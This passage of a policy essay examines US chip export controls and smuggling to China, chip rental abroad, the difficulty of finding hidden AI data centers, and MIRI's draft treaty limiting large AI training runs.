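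Few of the H200 chips arrived in China. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li (2026), *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American license covered up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

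That last figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. At roughly $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. Either the figure is too high or most of the stock came from other sales. Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, without explaining why. Blackwell and newer chips remain banned, so China can lawfully import almost no advanced Nvidia chips at the end of 2026.

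Each government had its own reasons for how it handled the licenses. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, and seems determined not to give suppliers the kind of leverage that reactor fuel suppliers had over Taiwan. In Washington, the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. An AI licensing body could face similar pressure if its government earned money from every license.

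### The smuggling cases

Journalists found the black market easily. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell banned chips, and one seller described an order of 2,000. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) lists six news outlets that independently found large-scale smuggling. One broker had arranged a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, and another had arranged a $103 million order.

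Middlemen, users and repair shops in China talked freely for GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) because the trade breaks American law but not Chinese law. Smugglers mostly hide the trade before the chips reach China, using the usual methods of sanctions evasion, such as shell companies, false paperwork and resale through third countries.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's chips, but a senior Commerce Department official contradicted him, according to Quartz. Prosecutors and investigators have since built several large cases. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's database.

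| Case | Status | Value | H100e allegedly diverted or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | US indictment | $2.5 billion | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Under investigation | about $1.7 billion | about 111,000 |
| Two cases in Singapore | Three arrests | $390 million | about 15,600 |
| Hao Global, Houston | Announced December 8, 2025; one guilty plea | $160 million | 1,776 |
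| ALX Solutions, California | Two arrests, August 2025 | tens of millions of dollars | about 1,600 |

Most of these are allegations that no court has tested, and a chip that left its lawful owner did not necessarily reach China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors traced $510 million of servers to China in April and May 2025, and say most of the rest went there too. The Houston network handled about 7,000 chips, according to the website Live in the Future, but the plea agreement supports a count of only 1,776 reaching China.

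Megaspeed is a cloud company that rented computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The American government had suspicions by late 2024, when its inspectors found powerful chips still in their boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia, according to *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a *Financial Times* investigation. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month.

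The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, when Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). As with North Korea's plutonium, the government noticed the problem long before it acted, and diplomacy probably contributed to the delay.

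### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought AI chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the time. Epoch AI reached it by averaging two estimates, one based on chips leaving lawful owners and the other on chips for sale in China.

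The estimate from the export side starts with the alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100e. A rough version of the calculation shows how it works. Count three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others, and about 190,000 are left. Take off a fifth for mistaken allegations, which leaves about 153,000. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is

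153,000 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI ran a simulation that drew each of these inputs at random many times, and got a median of 530,000.

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI thinks it is probably between 10% and 80%, though a note in the same study gives 10% to 60%. In the rough calculation, 10% would mean 1.5 million smuggled H100e and 80% would mean 190,000, which covers nearly all of the study's range for this method. The central guess of 25% may be reasonable, but it draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud rather than evidence about chips.

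The estimate from the Chinese side multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Its median is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

| H100e smuggled | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
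| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, many of them older and weaker than an H100. It estimated that they supplied between 1% and 40% of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI used much of CNAS's method for its count of sellers, so the three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. All three support the conclusion that smuggling was large, but they can't be used to tell whether it grew or shrank by, say, a third.

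Two groups working separately estimated China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100e, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that the figure is reliable only to within a factor of ten, mainly because of smuggling and computing power rented abroad. American officials know far less about China's chips than IAEA inspectors know about Japan's plutonium.

### Renting chips abroad

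The smuggling estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, because renting them was generally legal until November 2026. The controls restricted where chips could go but didn't restrict who could use them. A company in Shenzhen could log in to a data center in Malaysia and train a model there without anyone breaking the rules, as one investor explained in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

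Renting chips may have mattered more than smuggling them. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's AI computing power by more than 60%. A Chinese firm that could rent chips had less reason to pay a smuggler. Renting also gave smugglers cover, because Megaspeed had a lawful reason to import enormous numbers of chips.

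Nvidia and the US government both restricted chip rentals to Chinese customers in November. Nvidia required its overseas cloud partners to keep 51% for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The Commerce Department then issued a rule, in force since November 19, that requires a license to supply chips to any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

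The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A cluster of that size could reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks. The United States has therefore come close to requiring a license, for companies based in China, for clusters large enough to be a concern under the strictest published ban.

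### Whether licensed sales reduced smuggling

Nobody has published an estimate of chip smuggling in 2026. Prosecutions are a poor substitute because they come a year or more after the shipments, so a rise in cases could reflect smuggling in 2024 and 2025. The remaining evidence is the H20 episode and black-market prices.

During the three months in 2025 when the H20 needed a license, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips into China, according to a *Financial Times* investigation that Epoch AI cites. One reseller handled almost $400 million of them. When the United States reopened sales in July, black-market demand seemed to fall. This is the best evidence that lawful sales displace illegal ones, but it is thin. China soon restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling then recovered. The license requirement also began just as Blackwell chips were becoming available,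 and smugglers would have wanted those anyway. Epoch AI's own estimates cannot show whether lawful sales reduce smuggling, because they are based on the assumption that the largest sellers moved more chips while the requirement was in force.

The H200 licenses should have been a better test, since they lasted longer and covered a stronger chip. Black-market prices rose steeply, when they should have fallen if licensed chips had replaced smuggled ones. The table shows prices in China for a server with eight B300s, which are among the best Blackwell chips.

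| Date | Black-market price of a B300 server |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $550,000) |
| April 2026 | almost $1 million |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million |

The earliest price comes from TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). The April and June prices come from 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), which also gives a US price of about $400,000 for June. The November price comes from Downing. The latest price comes from 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on the *South China Morning Post*. By then, resellers in Shenzhen had no B300 servers left and were offering older models.

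Prices rose even for the H200, the licensed chip. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that in late October a seller in mainland China quoted about three times the previous year's price for an H200 server. The licensed stock was still in Hong Kong, where buyers could not get it, so the licenses had little chance to reduce demand for smuggled chips.

Enforcement explains much of the price rise. In June, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze, five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price to as much as $82,000 (James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). Smugglers were probably bringing in fewer chips, since prices rose as stocks ran out. But this decline reflects the risk of getting caught and isn't evidence of how licensing affects smuggling. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are also moving their 2027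 budgets toward Chinese chips, which would reduce smuggling regardless of US policy.

The November rule on renting is a test in the other direction, because it closed a lawful route. The price of renting a B300 in China rose by almost 10% in about two weeks, while the American price fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, so a worldwide shortage cannot explain the Chinese increase. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for resale after the rule. Some of them could end up with smugglers, in which case the rule would have added to the supply of smuggled chips. It is too early to know, and the empty shelves in Shenzhen suggest that few had arrived there by early December.

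A small calculation shows why lawful supply should help if it ever arrives. Suppose a smuggler buys a server for B, sells it for S, and loses the server if caught. Ignoring prison and other costs, smuggling pays as long as the chance of being caught is below

(S − B) / S

If B is $400,000, authorities would have to catch 64% of shipments at June's price of $1.1 million and 87% at December's $3 million. Enforcement that makes chips scarce also raises the reward for the remaining smugglers. If lawful sales brought the price down to $500,000, catching one shipment in five would be enough. Authorities may not manage even that, because they often discover a shipment only after it has arrived. The threat of prison also deters many people, whatever the price.

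Lawful sales therefore probably reduce smuggling when the lawful chip is nearly as good as the forbidden one and buyers can get it. Buyers could get the H20 for a short time, but it was a weak chip. The H200 is better, though it has less than half the computing power of a B300, and hardly anyone could get it. Likewise, an AI license that is slow to obtain or covers only outdated work would do little to draw anyone away from a covert program.

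### What would differ under a treaty

China never agreed to the US export controls, so it has no duty to stop chip smuggling, and its police have no reason to raid a shop selling smuggled H100s. If China joined an AI treaty and meant to comply, smugglers would face enforcement in China as well as abroad. They would probably move far fewer chips than they did in 2024 and 2025, and their customers would have to hide the data centers as well as the purchases. Treaty members could also track chips from the factory, as the MIRI draft proposes. The export controls did not require tracking, though the US Senate is considering such a requirement.

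The record is less reassuring about a government that joins a treaty and then cheats. Journalists found smugglers because they were businesses looking for customers. A ministry buying for its own secret program would not advertise, and it could order its customs service to let the shipment through. C4ADS (2026) used government records to identify purchases of restricted chips by Chinese universities and research institutes, but it found only 56 chips in about six months, and a government that wanted to hide such purchases would not publish them. Several hundred thousand smuggled chips would also already be in China when a treaty began, with no reliable record of who owns them.

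How much those chips matter depends on the treaty's compute limit. A single order of 2,400 H100s, which a broker described in 2024, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks. The chips in the Supermicro case went through a network of brokers, and someone would have to gather most of them into one project to reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year.

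## How small a hidden AI data center can be and still be found

To account for the chips already smuggled into China, inspectors under an AI treaty would have to find the data centers that hold them. How hard a data center is to find depends mostly on its size. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW of power. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container.

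### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how well each of their three enforcement tasks holds up as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

Keeping monitored chips from forbidden work gets more expensive but remains possible, because inspectors watch each chip separately. They would use cameras, meters on power and network traffic, and reruns of some declared work to see whether the results match. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) expects that cheats could get around the security features in chips, and the monitoring devices attached to them, until researchers make substantial progress on both. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could check declared data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. An agreement signed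 before then would have to rely more on resident inspectors and, as a last resort, on shutting sites down.

For now, governments should also still be able to bring new chips into monitored sites, because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. As a last resort, governments could halt production. A secret chip factory would be larger and easier to spot than the data center it supplied. The smuggling cases suggest that the risk is greater once finished chips pass through server makers and resellers, so tracking has to continue until each chip is installed.

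Finding chips that are already hidden is the first task to fail, because a small site has few staff, attracts little publicity and may have no unusual equipment outside. If inspectors can track new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts.

### What shows from above

The clearest outward sign of a data center is its cooling equipment, and it becomes more ordinary as the site gets smaller.

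| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100e fits in about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small is unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

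Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real cutoff could be anywhere in that gap. They acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

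Recognizing a data center in a photograph is also easier than searching a country for one. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, a hypothetical rate, inspectors who ran it on a million of them would have 10,000 false alarms to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch" and work better for following construction. Inspectors might therefore learn more from archived pictures of the construction than from a new picture of the finished roof.

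Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A cheating government could also withhold the records or generate the power on site.

Whether a data center can be detected depends on how many megawatts it uses, and newer chips provide more computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of a data center in Nebraska, estimates that the site has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of power for computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. The number of H100e per megawatt would therefore rise from about 840 to 2,300, so a site that stayed under 10 MW could by then hold more than 20,000 H100e.

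Data centers are harder to find when a state deliberately conceals them. Teague and colleagues thought a state was unlikely to put one on the seabed, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still to set up, since equipment can arrive in normal shipments and nobody would notice the staff. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They list concealment among the weakest parts of their analysis, and nobody has tested this range.

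### Counting the missing chips

Inspectors could also use sales records to work out how many chips are missing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures are probably in H100e rather than individual chips, because they match Epoch AI's estimates of each owner's share of total computing power.

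Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies that Epoch AI does not list separately, and 3.4 million belong to other owners. Most of these other owners are probably not hiding anything. Epoch AI thinks they are mainly smaller cloud companies, along with government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, roughly twice the hidden stock in the Plan A scenario.

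Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Epoch AI has looked only for large data centers, and the ones it has located hold just 15% of the total. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

The records are also best for the companies least able to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which a treaty's inspectors would most want to find.

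### How long a hidden cluster would need

A simple formula gives the time that a cluster needs for a training run:

time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that the run uses. At 40% utilization, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Ten thousand H100s do 4 × 10¹⁸ per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

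| Hidden H100s | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 9.5 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A low compute limit is far easier to break secretly than a high one. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 80 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and no known method could reliably find a cluster that small. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would take about 80,000 H100s, which is close to the largest hidden cluster that inspectors could not rule out.

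But breaking a low limit also achieves less. Ten thousand hidden H100s do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, whatever the legal limit. That is more than a hundred times the largest lawful run if the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about an eighth of it if the limit is 10²⁷. In the second case, the secret model would probably be worse than one the cheat could rent. A high legal limit thus reduces W, the gain from cheating, for any program small enough to hide easily. This advantage disappears for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could exceed even 10²⁷ FLOP within a year.

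A cluster of 80 chips would be of little use if a ban let members keep using older models, many of which took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A cheat would have to train a better model than those to gain anything.

The million or so untraced chips could do 10²⁷ FLOP in a month. In one place, they would need at least a gigawatt of power, which would be very hard to hide. If they were spread over a hundred sites, each site would be close to the smallest size that can be detected. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a paper from MIRI, warns that new methods could allow frontier training on hardware scattered in this way.

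### More than one training run, and less computing for each

The formula covers a single successful run, but a research program also needs compute for experiments, failed runs and tests of the finished model. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an article from Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's total computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100e. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e would have 0.6% of that capacity, and one of 100,000 would have 6%. A covert program has no customers to serve, so the gap in research capacity is smaller than these percentages suggest, though still large.

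Better algorithms help a cheat by reducing the computing needed for a given capability. If that amount fell to a third of its previous level each year (an invented rate), a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years, and 10,000 H100s could then reach it in under a year. To keep covering the same capability, a compute limit would have to fall at the same rate, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

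Some agreements would therefore restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations in the major models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100e to develop. No inspector could find every group of eight chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert laboratory would eventually need a bigger cluster to test its ideas. The threat of prison would also deter many researchers. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

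### People who might talk

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research:

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations |
| Watching declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, records on request |
| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what users ask models to do |
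| Keeping methods and models from spreading | 3 | Better security for algorithms and data |

Seventeen of the 28 apply to organizations or chips that inspectors already know about. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding them.

Whistleblowers need a reason to take the risk. Scher takes as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Offers of asylum could cover the informant's family too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's report containing a draft treaty, adds that countries would probably sign such a treaty only if many people feared AI, so some insiders would be willing to talk. That is reasonable for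 a large company, but a government hiding a project would choose people who did not share the fear.

Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological weapons program suggests that defections can be rare. Biopreparat had perhaps 1,500 specialists in deadly pathogens, and 17 years passed between the signing of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and Vladimir Pasechnik's defection. That is one major defection in about 25,000 person-years. At the same rate, a hidden AI project with 1,000 staff would have about an 18% chance of a defection in five years, and a project with 50 staff would have a 1% chance. One defection is weak evidence for a rate, and people who can travel freely and collect a reward would probably defect more often.

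Automation could further reduce the number of possible informants. Scher expects AI to do much or all of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. A covert project would then need chips and a capable model but few human experts.

Inspectors also need the right to follow up on tips. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right. Governments might be just as reluctant to use a similar right under an AI agreement, especially against a great power.

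### Suspicion under a ban, cover under a license

Under a strict ban, any unexplained large cluster is suspect, much as an unauthorized uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. This works best if few large clusters remain. A commenter on *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten's LessWrong summary of their paper, pointed out that many supporters of a pause would let companies keep running existing models. Big data centers would then still be common, and inspectors would have to work out what each one was doing.

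Licensing provides even more cover, because deliveries of chips, new power lines and job advertisements for data center engineers look normal in a country with a licensed AI industry. A licensee could also put a secret cluster inside a declared site, where satellite images would show nothing unusual. Baker and colleagues suggest checking buildings against their plans to find hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites.

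On the other hand, a license gives inspectors something to check a site against. In 2024 xAI obtained permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Aerial photographs the next spring showed 35. Without the permit, the extra 20 would not have stood out at such a large site. Licensing also puts inspectors on site. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

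Inspectors at licensed sites could catch some covert programs that began elsewhere. A cheat might test new methods on a few hidden chips and then want a large declared cluster to use those methods at full scale. Scher proposes reviewing the code of training runs on declared clusters for methods that inspectors have not seen before. Such a review would not catch a government that kept both the research and the training in hidden buildings.

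For those buildings, a ban works better than licensing if it also halts chip production, because the hidden stock of chips then stops growing and old chips eventually fail. Under licensing, new chips are still made and sold, so even a small leak adds to the hidden stock every year. If lawful sales were five million H100e a year and 1% were diverted (both numbers are invented), cheats would gain 50,000 H100e a year, enough for five sites at the 10 MW limit.

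## The MIRI draft treaty: prohibition above a compute limit

Halting chip production would keep the hidden stock from growing, but the most detailed published ban, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), would let factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can track them. Aaron Scher and three colleagues, who drafted the agreement, think researchers could need decades to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and they want to stop anyone from building it before then. The agreement would forbid large training runs and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, but it would let people keep using existing AI.

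### What members may do

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning more than 16 H100e in one cluster | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

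A technical body could make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The upper limit is slightly below the compute developers were using to train good models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but before training a model, nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do. They added the limit on further training because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those models can be downloaded by anyone, and although a treaty could not recall them, it could stop people from improving them much.

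Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed that threshold by accident. By the draft's arithmetic, which assumes a fast, low-precision number format, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the speed used in the previous section, reaching 10²⁴ would take about five years.

Large data centers would stay in private hands, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Article V gives members 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows one day for clusters above 10,000 H100e, ten days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. A country acting in good faith could therefore be in breach of Article V for more than a year, which would give a country that was hiding clusters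 a good excuse for not declaring them.

At a declared site, inspectors mainly have to distinguish training from the ordinary use of a finished model. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so slow cables can hinder training without stopping ordinary use. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

Members could buy new chips fairly easily, but equipment for making chips would need approval from both the United States and China. Otherwise a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The two governments could also cap the number of chips made each year so that nobody could stockpile them for a breakout.

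### Restricting research

With better algorithms, the same chips can train more capable AI, so the draft also restricts research into faster chips, training across scattered sites, and training methods for general-purpose AI. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host forbidden research, even when the work took place abroad. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

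There is some precedent for this in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. According to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), it remains unclear whether that is constitutional, because the main court case ended before a higher court could rule.

Inspectors would concentrate on people. Leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, and MIRI guesses that taking the 500 most important researchers off frontier work would cut algorithmic progress to about a third of its current rate. Limits on chips would slow this progress less, because researchers can develop many new methods on clusters too small for the treaty to cover.

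### Who decides

The United States and China would make up the treaty's Executive Council at first, though they could add other members. The council would act only by consensus, and either government could veto the technical body's decisions.

Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-member council that approved inspections by majority vote. The change probably makes the treaty easier for China and the United States to sign, but it is a serious weakness because they are also the two countries best able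 to cheat.

The veto does not block other sources of information. Inspectors would still have constant access to declared sites, and both powers would keep spying on each other. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation and asylum for themselves and their families. The draft does not require cash rewards, which governments might see as paying their citizens to defect. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 papers recommends whistleblower protection as an easy early step because it needs no new technology.

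Enforcement would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a forbidden project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. It could act alone if it had "credible evidence" of a serious violation. It would have to announce what would make it end the attack, and could not use it to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

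### Why a covert program might be too small

The most common objection is that China would sign the treaty and then cheat. MIRI's answer does not rely on trusting China or finding every chip. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 equivalents would escape monitoring, but inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, so the hidden stock should shrink as old chips wore out.

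A covert project would also have to recruit from a small group of researchers whom foreign governments were watching, and it could not test new methods at scale on monitored chips. It would have to avoid spies and whistleblowers for years, and discovery could lead to an attack. Any one of these obstacles might fail to stop the project, but it would have to get past all of them.

How convincing this is depends on how large the leak is within MIRI's range. Suppose a tenth of the hidden chips fail each year (an invented rate, since MIRI knows of no good estimate). A cluster of 10,000 H100e would do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in its first year and 1.3 × 10²⁷ over its whole life, which is enough for about one very large training run and no experiments. But a cluster of 500,000 H100e, with nearly a third of OpenAI's computing capacity, could do 10²⁷ FLOP in two months.

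The top of the range is therefore large enough for a serious program, unless the chips are too scattered to use together. Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, 660,000 H100e, already exceeds that figure. So MIRI's answer depends on the Chinese government finding most of those chips and handing them over for monitoring. MIRI acknowledges that nobody can know in advance whether the leak would be small enough.

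Members would also have less reason to cheat than under a complete shutdown, because they could keep running and selling existing models. OpenAI, for example, might become a company that only builds products, with American and Chinese auditors on site. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new chips, and MIRI suggests that members also refuse to import AI services from them.

Letting members keep existing models was safer in August 2025, when MIRI proposed it, than it is now. The models available then did not seem able to advance AI research much on their own. AI now does a growing share of that research, so a covert project could use a lawful model to do its research. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask models to do, which is much harder than noticing a large training run and impossible for a copy running on hidden chips.

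### How its authors think it could fail

The main threats, according to Scher and colleagues, are countries that never join and secret state projects in countries that do. They also worry about sudden breakthroughs. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. A different kind of AI that needed few chips could make the agreement useless.

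In the 2025 talk, Scher said small data centers and the research ban were the hardest parts to verify. Scher also feared that the United States and China would each set some chips aside before inspectors arrived and send a few top scientists to work with them. A long negotiation would give both countries plenty of time.

The draft also leaves most of the world's AI chips running, so a country that openly broke the treaty might need little time to build a superintelligence. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them could extend that to a decade or more. MIRI kept the chips because it thinks monitoring can work and because people would otherwise lose a lot of useful AI.

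The treaty could collapse without anyone cheating. Leaders who suspect a covert project may have to weigh the risk that it succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. MIRI expects that countries with their own chips might join the race if they doubted that anyone could stop the other project. In an earlier example, a government trusted its own engineers more than its rival's, so it preferred to build once it was more than 50% sure that the rival was cheating. Poor inspections could make a government that suspicious of a country that was complying.

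One proposed remedy is a supervised "shadow" project, which would use only as many chips as a covert project might have, to find out what the covert project could achieve. MIRI is undecided about this. The shadow project would replace some guesswork with evidence, but its researchers would have to do the work that the treaty forbids. It would also create a licensed developer under the ban, with staff who knew how to exceed the limit.

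### Algorithmic progress and a fixed limit

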